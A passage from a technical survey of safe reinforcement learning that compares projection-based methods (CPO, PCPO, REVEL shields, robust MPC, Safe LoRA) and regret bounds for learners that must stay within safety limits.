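| Update | New parameters | Length | Change in reward | Still over the limit by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO's recovery step | (0, 0.5) | 1 | −0.80 | 0.2 |
| PCPO's step and projection | (0.60, 0.3) | 1.34 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Half the possible cost reduction | (0.87, 1.0) | 1 | +0.12 | 0.7 |

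PCPO seems to do best here, but its update is 34% longer than the trust region allows. The straight-line predictions are less reliable at that distance, so the true cost may still be above the limit.

### The bounds for one update

For KL projection from a policy within the budget, Yang and colleagues bound how much a single update can go wrong:

$$J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

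As before, $\delta$ is the size of the trust region, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $d$ the cost limit. In each state, the new policy's actions have an average advantage, computed with the old policy's values. The largest absolute value of this average over all states is $\epsilon_R$, and $\epsilon_C$ is the same quantity for the cost advantage. The first bound is negative, so it limits the drop in return but doesn't guarantee a gain.

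The proof uses the fact that projecting onto a convex set can't move the new policy further from any policy already in the set. If the old policy is in the set, the projected policy therefore stays in the trust region. If the old policy exceeds the cost limit, this argument fails and $\delta$ in both bounds becomes $\delta + b^2/(2a^\top H^{-1} a)$, so the guarantee weakens the further the policy is over the limit.

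Achiam and colleagues had already proved the same two bounds for CPO, so the projection does not worsen the worst-case guarantees. But the bounds are very loose. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, $\delta$ was $10^{-4}$ and $\gamma$ was mostly 0.995, which makes the factor in front of $\epsilon_C$ about 563. On a task where the limit is 5, an $\epsilon_C$ of just 0.01 would allow the expected cost to exceed the limit by 5.6.

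### Dividing the budget among states

CPO and PCPO average the cost over all states. Chow and colleagues give each state its own limit, by means of a Lyapunov function. This is a function $\ell(x)$ that is at most $d$ in the starting state and satisfies

$$c(x) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x')\right] \le \ell(x)$$

everywhere. One can read $\ell(x)$ as the budget left in state $x$, which has to cover the cost now and the budget passed on to the next state. Applying the inequality at every step shows that the total expected cost is at most $d$.

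In practice, Chow and colleagues start from a policy within the budget and let the new policy raise the expected future cost in each state by at most $(1-\gamma)$ times the unused budget. If the budget is 5, the current policy uses 3 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the allowance is 0.02 per state. A policy that used the full allowance at every step would add 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2 to the total, which equals the unused budget. The increase can't exceed 2 whichever states the new policy visits, so with an exact estimate of future costs the limit holds without a trust region.

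The learner can enforce these limits by projecting either parameters or actions. Projecting the parameters would require satisfying one limit per state, and there may be infinitely many states. Chow and colleagues replace these limits with an average over sampled states, which gives the constraint in CPO. The guarantee then depends again on the new policy visiting states similar to those sampled. Action projection keeps a separate limit for each state and needs only a small correction each time.

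Setting a separate limit for each state can also reduce the return. Once the policy has used up its budget, the allowance is zero in every state, so the policy can't accept more cost in one state in exchange for less in another, even when that would raise the return. An averaged limit allows such exchanges. However, in simulations by Chow and colleagues, action projection often learned faster and violated the limit less than projection onto an averaged limit. They think action projection restricts each update less and gives smoother gradients.

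### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues introduced two simulated tasks that later papers reused. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running along a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe zone. In Gather, it collects apples and should avoid bombs. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged robot and, for Circle only, a simple humanoid. CPO brought the cost almost directly to its limit and kept it there, while a Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. Fixed penalties were hard to set. For the four-legged robot in Circle, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, but with a weight of 5 the policy never learned to earn any reward.

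On all tasks but one, these results include a safety margin. Achiam and colleagues predicted how likely the agent was to enter an unsafe state soon, added this prediction to the cost, and measured CPO against the stricter total. Without the margin, CPO narrowly failed to meet the true limit.

Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with CPO on the same two tasks and on two traffic simulations. They reported that PCPO had less than a third as many violations and earned about 15% more reward. CPO gains more in the one-step example, but that example starts within the budget, and Yang and colleagues observed that CPO spent more updates on recovery when they tightened the limits. They also left out the safety margin that Achiam and colleagues had used, which probably made CPO look worse than it would have with the margin.

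Neither distance was consistently better. Euclidean projection usually kept the cost lower, while KL projection gave steadier improvement. The Euclidean version eventually earned more reward in Circle with the four-legged robot but less in Gather with the point mass, as expected if the two versions stop at different policies. In a traffic-light task, PCPO with KL projection violated the limit more often than TRPO, which has no cost limit. The learner approximates $H^{-1}a$ iteratively, and ten iterations were too few for an accurate result.

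A limit on expected cost can still allow many violations. In Gather with the point mass, the limit was 0.1 bombs per episode. Each update used 50,000 steps, in episodes of at most 15 steps, so a policy exactly on the limit would hit an average of at least 330 bombs between one update and the next.

Chow and colleagues also trained a robot to drive to a goal, with a limit on the total energy of its collisions, so that it could touch walls but not ram them. All the methods ended above the limit, which Chow and colleagues attribute to approximation errors, randomness and an overly strict threshold. They then ran a policy with action projection on a real robot in an office. It travelled 500 metres, avoided people, and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path.

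These experiments show which method did better, but they don't measure how much return is lost to the projection, because none of them includes the best return attainable within the budget.

### Where these methods stand now

Later work is less favourable to both methods. A central criticism of CPO in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (FOCOPS, 2020) is that it needs recovery steps. In *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), Milosevic, Müller and Scherf write that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it, because its cost estimates are noisy and the limit has no effect until the policy is close to it. They consider PCPO more stable but worse at earning reward. The lower reward conflicts with the 15% gain that Yang and colleagues reported, though it fits the shorter steps in the example.

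Milosevic and colleagues' own method, C-TRPO, avoids projection by changing the measure of distance so that any policy on the cost limit is infinitely far away. Every trust region then lies within the budget, and updates near the limit move along it. With exact calculations, a learner that started within the budget would never leave it. In practice the costs are estimates, so C-TRPO still needs recovery steps. Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised version with infinitely small steps converges to the best policy within the budget. They also report fewer violations than common alternatives, with competitive returns.

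A follow-up, *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), applies the idea to PPO. It reports better performance and tighter control of the cost than existing methods that learn from their current policy's data, and disputes the common view that enforcing a limit during training lowers the final return.

Computing time is another objection to trust regions. *CAPSULE* (2026) describes PCPO as needing more computation than CPO because both of its steps use second-order information, the kind contained in $H$. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, point to earlier tests in which simpler methods did as well or better, but they keep a version of the projection. When the policy is over its limit, they calculate the shortest Euclidean step back to the limit and include a fraction of that step in the gradient of a Lagrangian method. They consider the full step too aggressive when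 the gradients are noisy. The extra term is zero when the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) covers eight simulated environments at three levels of difficulty, and counts a policy as safe if its cost is below 25. Its two strongest baselines were P3O, which uses penalties, and FOCOPS. FOCOPS first finds an improved policy within the limit, ignoring whether the network can represent it, then projects it onto the policies that the network can represent. This projection can take the policy back over the limit. FOCOPS met the limit in 83% of the 24 cases, and in six cases it had the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. PPO with a Lagrangian penalty met the limit most often.

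## What is lost when each update must land among policies proved safe?

Methods such as PCPO permit occasional failures and only estimate whether a policy meets its cost limit. A stricter rule is to adopt a new policy only with a proof that it can't reach a failure state. Such proofs are hard to obtain for neural networks. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best verification methods of the time could not verify any of the networks from its control tasks within half an hour. Verification that slow is impractical for a learner that updates its network thousands of times.

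Designers can avoid having to verify the network itself by proving safety only for a simple rule that takes over when necessary, or by replacing the network with a controller that is safe by construction. Either choice narrows the range of policies the learner can reach.

### A simple rule that guards a network

The algorithm of Anderson and colleagues, REVEL, uses a network $f$ that proposes actions and a shield $g$, a simple rule that takes over when a proposal might be unsafe. It also needs an invariant $\phi$, a set of states that the shield provably never leaves. The set must include all starting states and no failure states. The proof relies on a worst-case model, which lists every next state that could follow from a given state and action. The machine executes

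$$h(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if every possible next state lies in } \phi \\ g(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, a cart at position $x$ moves to $x + u + w$, where the disturbance $w$ is at most 0.1 in either direction. The cart starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and must stay between −1 and 1. The shield moves it halfway back to the centre, $u = -x/2$. From 0.5, this takes the cart to 0.35 at most, so the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is a valid invariant. If the network proposes 0.15 at $x = 0.2$, the cart executes it, because the next position will be between 0.25 and 0.45. If the network proposes 0.4, the next position could be 0.7, which is outside the interval, so the cart executes the shield's action of −0.1 instead.

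The rejected action was safe. The interval from −1 to 1 is also an invariant for this shield, and with that larger set the cart would have executed the network's proposal. So the lost return depends on both the shield and the invariant the engineers manage to prove.

Learning begins with a shield that engineers write by hand. Each round then has three steps:

1. *Lift.* The network learns to imitate the current shield. An imperfect copy is not dangerous, because safety depends only on $g$ and $\phi$.
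2. *Update.* The learner improves the network by policy gradient steps, while $g$ and $\phi$ stay fixed.
3. *Project.* The algorithm looks for the shield that most closely imitates the improved policy and has a safety proof of its own. This shield and its invariant start the next round.

### Finding the nearest provable rule

REVEL's shields divide the state space into regions and apply one linear rule in each. To improve a shield, the algorithm splits a region in two and fits a new linear rule to each part. To fit these rules, it finds a box of parameter values around the current ones where a verifier can prove every rule safe. It then takes a gradient step towards the network's behaviour, clamps the result to the box, and builds a new box around the new values.

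For the cart, rules of the form $u = -kx$ are safe when $k$ is between 0.1 and 1.9. The current shield has $k = 0.5$, and the verifier might prove that the box from 0.4 to 0.6 is safe. If the network behaves like a rule with $k = 0.2$, the first gradient step might lead to 0.35, which the algorithm clamps to 0.4. The next box might run from 0.3 to 0.5, and a few more steps reach 0.2. If the network behaves like a rule with $k = 0.05$, the search can get no closer than 0.1. The verifier only has to examine a narrow strip of rules along the way, which is far easier than finding all the safe ones.

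### What the regret bound leaves out

Anderson and colleagues bound the average shortfall of the shields $g_1, \dots, g_T$ from the best shield in the class, $g^*$:

$$J(g^*) - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(g_t)\right] = O\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + \beta + L_J\,\zeta\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, and $\epsilon$ is the projection error, the distance between the shield that the search finds and the exact closest one. The gradient is biased by sampling, which contributes $\beta$, and by the shield, which acts with probability at most $\zeta$. When the shield acts, the executed action doesn't depend on the network, so that step provides no information about how to improve the network. The constant $L_J$ limits how fast the gradient of the return can change.

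More rounds reduce only the $1/T$ term. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the square root is 0.14 after 100 rounds and never falls below 0.1. In the experiments, Anderson and colleagues computed only five new shields per run, which makes the square root at least 0.45.

The published proof of the last term drops a constant that doesn't shrink with $\zeta$, but this gap is easy to repair. The missing part of the gradient comes only from steps on which the shield acts, and each step's contribution is bounded under the proof's existing assumptions. The bias from the shield is therefore at most a constant times $\zeta$, although that constant need not be $L_J$.

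The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The return must be concave in the policy, which is rare in control tasks. The proof also treats the shields as a linear space, in which the average of two shields is another shield. But if one safe rule passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may drive into it.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the bound only compares the shields with $g^*$, the best shield in the class. It does not include the difference between $g^*$ and the best safe policy.

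### The experiments of 2020

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. They compared it with CPO, with DDPG (the predecessor of TD3) trained with a penalty for violations in its reward, and with a version of REVEL that kept its first shield throughout. The table shows average violations per run for CPO and DDPG, which had no shield, and REVEL's computing time in minutes.

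| Task | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | Network updates (min) | Shield updates (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 32 | 89 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 16 | 157 |
| Road, two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 | 17 | 325 |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 16 | 213 |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 16 | 425 |
| Obstacle off the path | 12.4 | 1.0 | 72 | 464 |
| Obstacle on the path | 96 | 118.6 | 73 | 361 |
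| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 22 | 2 |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 18 | 1 |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 73 | 265 |

REVEL's proofs rule out violations for a fixed number of steps if the hand-built worst-case models are correct. CPO's requirement was easier because its cost limit was 1 instead of 0.

REVEL's return was similar to or better than DDPG's on seven tasks and slightly worse on two. It was better than CPO's on four and slightly worse on two. These results are shown as curves and aren't compared with the best return a safe policy could achieve, so they don't show how much return REVEL lost by being restricted to provable shields.

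Comparison with the fixed-shield version gives a better idea of the loss from a small safe set, because the two versions differ only in whether the shield is updated. Updating the shield raised the return on four of the ten tasks, by a wide margin on the noisy road and the mountain car. In cruise control, where the aim is to follow another car closely without hitting it, the car with updated shields closed the gap faster and braked later than the car with the fixed shield, still without a crash. On the other six tasks, updating the shield gave no clear advantage, though on most of them it took hours of computation.

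### A floor that training does not remove

A simple rule may not be able to describe the best safe policy. For example, suppose the braking vehicle, whose highest safe speed at distance $d$ is $\sqrt{2d}$, is driving in fog, and the visible distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The reward is its speed, and each decision is independent of the others. Under the best safe policy, the vehicle always drives at $\sqrt{2d}$, and its average reward is 1.33.

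Now suppose the verifier can only handle linear rules. A straight line that stays below the curve can at best run from speed 0 at distance 0 to speed 2 at distance 2, which gives an average speed of 1. The learner may find this line after ten updates or ten million, but it can't do better. Allowing more pieces recovers most of the difference:

| Linear pieces | Average speed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
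| 1 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.6% |
| No restriction | 1.33 | 0 |

With $n$ well-placed pieces, the loss is $25\%/n^2$. Under the classification used so far, this is a loss from a small safe set, except that the set now contains policies instead of actions.

In this example, each extra piece needs only one more check, but splitting each of six state variables into four pieces would produce 4,096 regions. REVEL avoids a full grid by choosing where to split. Even so, verification took 87% of its computing time on average, excluding the pendulum and cruise control tasks, which had simple safety conditions. Going from one dimension to two roughly doubled the time for shield updates on both road tasks.

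The network lets REVEL avoid part of this loss. If the invariant is large enough, the network can follow the curve while the shield remains a crude set of straight lines. The class of shields then limits the return only by limiting which invariants the verifier can prove. An engineer who discards the network after training and runs only the last shield loses this advantage.

### A controller that carries its own proof

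Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, do without a neural network. Their policy is a robust predictive controller, like the predictive filters on actions but choosing the action itself. It predicts the next state as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + b + w_t, \qquad w_t \in W$$

and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward among those that satisfy the constraints for every disturbance in $W$. The learner can adjust the reward weights in the plan, the feedback that counteracts disturbances, and the shape of $W$. To explore, the controller adds a random term to the plan's objective and keeps the constraints, so exploratory actions come with the same guarantee.

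Some parameter values would destroy the guarantee, for example by making $W$ too small. Gros and Zanon (2020), in *Learning for MPC with Stability & Safety Guarantees*, therefore confine each update to a set $\Theta_{\text{safe}}$. With these parameters, the controller can always find another plan, it keeps the system stable, and its model covers every transition recorded so far. Written for rewards, the update is

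$$\theta_{p+1} = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta_{\text{safe}}} \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \theta - \left(\theta_p + \alpha H^{-1}\nabla_\theta J\right)\right\rVert_H^2$$

This is an ordinary gradient step followed by a projection. The matrix $H$ ideally approximates the negated curvature of the return, much like the weights that Lin and Xu use for actions. Because the learner projects after every step and continues from the projected parameters, it converges to the best parameters in $\Theta_{\text{safe}}$, or to a local optimum, if the gradients are accurate and the steps are small enough.

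*Closed-loop Performance Optimization of Model Predictive Control with Robustness Guarantees* (2024) first tunes the controller for performance, then looks for the nearest parameters that satisfy the constraints on a sample of disturbances and starting states. This has the same weakness as projecting a finished Q-learning policy, since the nearest safe parameters may not be the safe ones that perform best.

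Gros and Zanon prove that if any safe and stable policy exists for the model, some robust predictive controller is also safe and stable. The proof builds the controller from the safe policy, so it doesn't help find a safe policy. In practice, engineers choose a manageable number of parameters, and that choice again limits the return.

In a simulation by Zanon and Gros, the true disturbances filled a regular octagon, but $W$ had only four sides. A square drawn tightly around an octagon has 21% more area, so a controller with a square $W$ would guard against disturbances that never occur. The learner can still adjust where $W$ fits tightly. When the target moved to the upper position limit of 1, the learner reshaped $W$ on the side that affected that limit, which cut the safety margin there by about 0.019. The smallest convex shape around the recorded disturbances had 28 sides. Zanon and Gros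 did not use it as $W$ because more sides make the margins require more computation and add constraints to every plan. Even with four sides, computing the margins took about twice as long as planning.

They used Q-learning, which can reduce performance further. It fits value estimates instead of maximising the return directly, so with few parameters it generally doesn't find the best controller that those parameters can represent. They expect policy gradients to do better if the learner corrects the bias that constrained exploration introduces.

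### When the data contradict the model

Suppose the engineers no longer know how large the cart's disturbances can be, and the reward rises as the cart approaches the limit at 1. The largest disturbance on record is 0.06. An update based on reward alone would set the assumed maximum at 0.03 and aim for 0.97, but the projection keeps the assumed maximum at 0.06, so the cart aims for 0.94. A disturbance of 0.08 then pushes the cart to 1.02, and the cart violates the limit for the first time on the same step that shows the assumed maximum was too low.

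In Zanon and Gros's method, the controller then enlarges $W$ at once to include the new disturbance, even if this lowers the reward. The cart would aim for 0.92 from then on. The larger $W$ also requires wider margins, which may leave the controller without any valid plan from its current state. To keep it running, Zanon and Gros let it exceed the state limits at a high penalty. They expect it to regain safety quickly in most cases, but the guarantee does not hold until it does.

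They point out that no finite amount of data can prove that a bounded set contains all future disturbances. Their theorem therefore bounds the probability of ever violating a constraint by $1 - \eta$, where $\eta$ is the probability, given the data, that the model covers everything that can happen. They acknowledge that $\eta$ is difficult to compute. In *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) likewise describe the guarantees of predictive control as relative to a particular model.

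Assuming a maximum of 0.1 from the start would have prevented the cart's violation, but it would have given up 0.04 of position at every step. More data can reduce this kind of loss. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a controller that alternates between seeking informative data while pursuing its main objective and pursuing that objective alone. In a simulated energy system, its economic performance was comparable to that of a controller with full knowledge of the system. Its safety guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

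### Switching between safe controllers

Switching from one safe controller to another can be unsafe, because the second controller's guarantee covers only the states from which it can find a plan. The car on the wet road had this problem when its permitted speed fell below its current speed.

Gros and Zanon run the old and new controllers in parallel and switch as soon as the new one finds a valid plan. But the old controller may never bring the system to a state where the new one can find such a plan, and then learning stops. To avoid this, they shorten the update after a set number of failed attempts, because a small enough change leaves the set of suitable states almost the same. Alternatively, they add a constraint that guarantees the new controller will have a plan at the next step if the model is correct.

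Neither version can get stuck forever unless the model is wrong. The proof assumes that random disturbances keep the system moving, so it can't stay indefinitely in a very small region where the new controller has no plan. With these remedies, a blocked update delays learning but doesn't permanently lower the return.

The theory covers nonlinear systems, but the examples use linear models because they keep the calculations manageable. Zanon and Gros also simulated a nonlinear evaporator with a linear model, which treats every departure from linearity as a disturbance and so makes $W$ larger than it would otherwise be. Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025), in *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, let the learner tune part of the safety condition itself, which sets how quickly the system may approach a limit. One version does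 this with a neural network. They report better performance without loss of safety in simulations with fixed and moving obstacles, although the simulated system was only a point mass driven by its acceleration.

### Projected fine-tuning of language models

Developers of language models also project updates, but for a different purpose. They train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and users then fine-tune these models on their own data. Many users do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even if the data contain nothing malicious.

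*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and Yu, 2024) projects the LoRA weights of selected layers onto a subspace associated with safe behaviour. If that subspace were the single direction (1, 0), an update of (0.3, 0.4) would become (0.3, 0). The removed part, (0, 0.4), might have undone some of the safety training, but it might also have helped with the new task.

Hsu and colleagues report that, with the projection, models fine-tuned on purely malicious data stayed about as safe as the original model. When the data mixed harmless and malicious examples, the projection reduced the harm and preserved performance on the user's task. This suggests the subspace kept most of what those tasks needed.

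Safe LoRA's subspace is an estimate, and no proof shows that every update within it is safe, whereas in REVEL a verifier checks every rule in the box before the algorithm projects onto it. Safe LoRA also doesn't make exploration safe, because the model learns from a fixed set of examples and the projection is meant to preserve its existing behaviour.

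## How much longer does learning take when every step must be safe?

In the drone and car simulations, filtered learners often improved faster than unfiltered ones, partly because they crashed less. A theoretical bound on regret, the reward lost during learning, must hold for every task of a given type, including those where staying safe slows learning.

The comparator is the policy or action against which regret is measured. If regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average regret per round falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. It takes eight times as many if regret grows like $T^{2/3}$.

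### When the safe set is known

Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, considered a learner that is given a convex set $C$ at the start. In each round it picks an action $u_t$ from $C$ and then sees that round's reward function $f_t$, which is concave and may change from round to round. Regret is measured against the single action in $C$ with the highest total reward over all $T$ rounds, chosen in hindsight. Since that action must also be in $C$, regret doesn't include the loss from the constraint or from a small safe set.

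The learner takes a step of size $\eta$ along the gradient $g_t$ of $f_t$, projects the result, and continues from the projected action:

$$u_{t+1} = P(u_t + \eta\, g_t)$$

The proof relies on the same fact as PCPO's bounds, that projection never moves a point further from any member of a convex set. To see why, let $p$ be the projection of a point $y$, and let $v$ be any point of $C$. The line from $p$ to $v$ lies in $C$, and no point on it is closer to $y$ than $p$ is. A small move from $p$ towards $v$ therefore can't bring us closer to $y$, which means that $(y-p)^\top(v-p) \le 0$. Then

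$$\lVert y - v\rVert^2 = \lVert y-p\rVert^2 + 2(y-p)^\top(p-v) + \lVert p-v\rVert^2 \ge \lVert p-v\rVert^2$$

Now let $u^*$ be the comparator. Applying this fact to the learner's step gives

$$\lVert u_{t+1}-u^*\rVert^2 \le \lVert u_t + \eta g_t - u^*\rVert^2 = \lVert u_t-u^*\rVert^2 - 2\eta\, g_t^\top(u^*-u_t) + \eta^2\lVert g_t\rVert^2$$

Because $f_t$ is concave, the reward lost in round $t$ is at most $g_t^\top(u^*-u_t)$. Rearranging the inequality and adding up all rounds cancels the intermediate distances. If $D$ is the largest distance between two points of $C$ and no gradient is longer than $G$, what remains is

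$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t(u^*) - f_t(u_t)\right] \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\, G^2 T}{2} = DG\sqrt{T} \quad\text{for}\quad \eta = \frac{D}{G\sqrt{T}}$$

For the square between −1 and 1 in each coordinate, $D$ is about 2.83. With gradients of length at most 1, the learner loses at most 2,828 in a million rounds, or 0.0028 per round on average.

The projection affects only the first inequality in the proof. Without the projection, that inequality would be an equality and the rest of the proof would be the same. So projecting onto a known convex set does not change the $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

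The learner here sees the whole reward function after each round, whereas a robot sees only the reward for the action it took. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) studies this harder case. In both cases, the learner already knows which actions are safe.

### When the learner has to find the limit

An operator who sets electricity prices to manage demand may not know how customers will respond, but still mustn't overload the grid. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) models such problems as a linear bandit, which has a single state and an expected reward of $\mu^\top u$ for action $u$, where the vector $\mu$ is unknown. An action is safe if $\mu^\top B u \le c$. The learner knows $B$ and $c$ and observes a noisy reward after each action, but never observes $\mu^\top B u$.

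Regret compares the learner's actions with the best action in the true safe set. The learner can only use actions it can certify as safe, so while the certified set is too small, the resulting loss adds to its regret.

The Safe-LUCB algorithm has two phases. For the first $T'$ rounds, it takes random actions from a small set, which is safe because engineers know an upper bound on the length of $\mu$. After that, it keeps a confidence set of values that contains $\mu$ with high probability. It allows only actions that are safe for every value in the confidence set, and picks the one with the highest reward under the most favourable value in that set.

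How long the first phase has to be depends on the safety gap, the distance between the limit and the best safe action's constraint value:

$$\Delta = c - \mu^\top B u^*$$

Suppose first that $\Delta$ is positive. The learner can certify $u^*$ once its uncertainty about the constraint is smaller than $\Delta$. Uncertainty falls like $1/\sqrt{T'}$, so this takes $1/\Delta^2$ rounds, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Afterwards the learner does as well as one without a safety constraint, with regret of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$.

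If $\Delta$ is zero, the best action lies exactly on the limit. Any remaining uncertainty then excludes it, however small that uncertainty is. After $T'$ rounds of exploration, the certified set stops short of the limit by about $1/\sqrt{T'}$, and the learner loses roughly that much in every later round. The total is about

$$T' + \frac{T}{\sqrt{T'}}$$

Longer exploration raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting $T'$ to order $T^{2/3}$ balances them best and gives regret of order $T^{2/3}\log T$.

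For $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, leaving out constants and logarithms, the two rates give regrets of 1,000 and 10,000, or average losses per round of 0.001 and 0.01. At the slower rate, the learner would need a billion rounds to reduce its average loss to 0.001.

The faster bound also requires the learner to know $\Delta$ or a positive lower bound on it. Amani and colleagues suggest estimating the gap during exploration and stopping once exploration has lasted long enough for the estimated gap. This reduced regret in their simulation, but they don't prove a better rate. A very small gap helps little. Over a million rounds, certifying an action with a gap of 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds of exploration, as many as for a gap of zero.

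With a linear reward and a convex set of actions, a positive gap means that the safety constraint doesn't lower the best return. If some unsafe action had a higher reward than $u^*$, a small move from $u^*$ towards it would raise the reward and still be safe, so $u^*$ wouldn't be the best safe action. The faster rate therefore applies to tasks where the constraint causes no loss. If the constraint does lower the best return, the best safe action is on the limit, and Amani and colleagues prove only the slower rate.

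Amani and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could improve on their regret of order $T^{2/3}$. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) describes a modification of its own algorithm that has regret of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ in the same setting, so an unknown limit does not make $T^{2/3}$ unavoidable.

The learning time also depends on the kind of constraint. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) requires every action to have an expected reward above a fixed threshold, and gives the learner one action known to be safe. The algorithm mixes safe actions with exploratory ones to enlarge the safe set, and its expected regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. This constraint is easier in one respect, because the action with the highest expected reward is also furthest above the threshold.

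### Corrections that double as exploration

The linear-quadratic regulator is a standard control problem in which a controller keeps a system near a target without using too much effort. In one dimension, the system moves according to

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t$$

where $w_t$ is a random disturbance, and the reward is $-(q x_t^2 + r u_t^2)$ with positive weights $q$ and $r$. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a learner that doesn't know $a$ and $b$. At every step it has to keep the expected next state, $ax + bu$, between two limits. If the disturbances are bounded, this is equivalent to strict limits on the state itself.

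Their second paper, Schiffer and Janson (2025), uses the best truncated linear controller, chosen with full knowledge of $a$ and $b$, as its comparator. Such a controller applies $u = -Kx$ when that is safe and the closest safe action otherwise, so it is a linear rule followed by a projection. Earlier work used the best linear rule that is safe without truncation, which can be a much weaker standard. With unbounded disturbances, the only such rule is $K = a/b$, which would return the state to zero in one step if there were no disturbance, however much effort that takes. Neither comparator is the best safe controller overall, which has no closed form even when $a$ and $b$ are known.

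A learner that follows a linear rule can't work out $a$ and $b$ separately. With $K = 0.5$, the expected next state is $(a - 0.5b)x$, so the learner can estimate only $a - 0.5b$ from the data. Suppose the true system has $a = b = 1$, the limits are −1 and 1, and a large disturbance has pushed the state to 3. Under the linear rule, the action would be −1.5 and the expected next state would be 1.5. If the learner considers three systems possible, it needs an action of −2.33 to be safe under all of them. The table shows the expected next state for each system.

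| Possible system | State 1, action −0.5 | State 3, action −1.5 | State 3, action −2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.6$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| $a = 1.2$, $b = 1.4$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |

The linear rule produces the same prediction for all three systems, so its data can't distinguish them. The learner can tell them apart by repeating the corrected action enough times to average out the disturbances. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration" because the learner doesn't have to add random actions. Action aliasing prevents the learner from seeing differences between its proposals, but each executed action can still provide information about the system.

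If corrections happen in a constant share of steps, the error in $a$ and $b$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$. This rate matters because errors reduce the return more when there are limits. Without limits, an estimation error of size $e$ lowers the return by only about $e^2$ per step, since the return is flat near its maximum. With limits, the learner has to keep a margin proportional to $e$, which can lower the return by an amount proportional to $e$ at every step. A single period of exploration then leads to a total loss that grows like $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps, as in the bandit. If the error keeps falling like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the total loss grows only like $\sqrt{T}$.

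The first paper proves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, when the disturbances are large enough relative to the limits, and of order $T^{2/3}$ for other disturbances. Both results assume that very large disturbances are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer, and both hold for any class of comparators that meets certain continuity conditions.

The second paper shows that truncated linear controllers meet these conditions, and obtains $\sqrt{T}$ for small disturbances too. Its algorithm explores for about $\sqrt{T}$ steps and then checks how large the disturbances are relative to the limits. If they are small, it uses the best controller for the problem without limits and corrects the action when necessary. This happens in at most about $T^{-1/4}$ of steps, and each correction reduces performance by about $T^{-1/4}$. For a million steps, ignoring constants, that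 is a loss of 0.03 on 3% of steps, or 1,000 in total.

No algorithm can in general do better than $\sqrt{T}$ even without limits, so in this problem safety doesn't change the rate. However, the proof covers only one state variable and one control, and it requires a starting controller known to keep the system inside the limits by a small margin. The earlier $T^{2/3}$ results cover systems with more variables, and Schiffer and Janson leave open whether $\sqrt{T}$ is possible for those systems under all disturbances.

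### Room below the limit

With a limit on expected cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process, the difficulty depends on how far below the limit a policy can stay. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, count the samples a learner needs to find a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the comparator's. The comparator is the best policy that respects the limit. There are $S$ states and $A$ actions, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner needs

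$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

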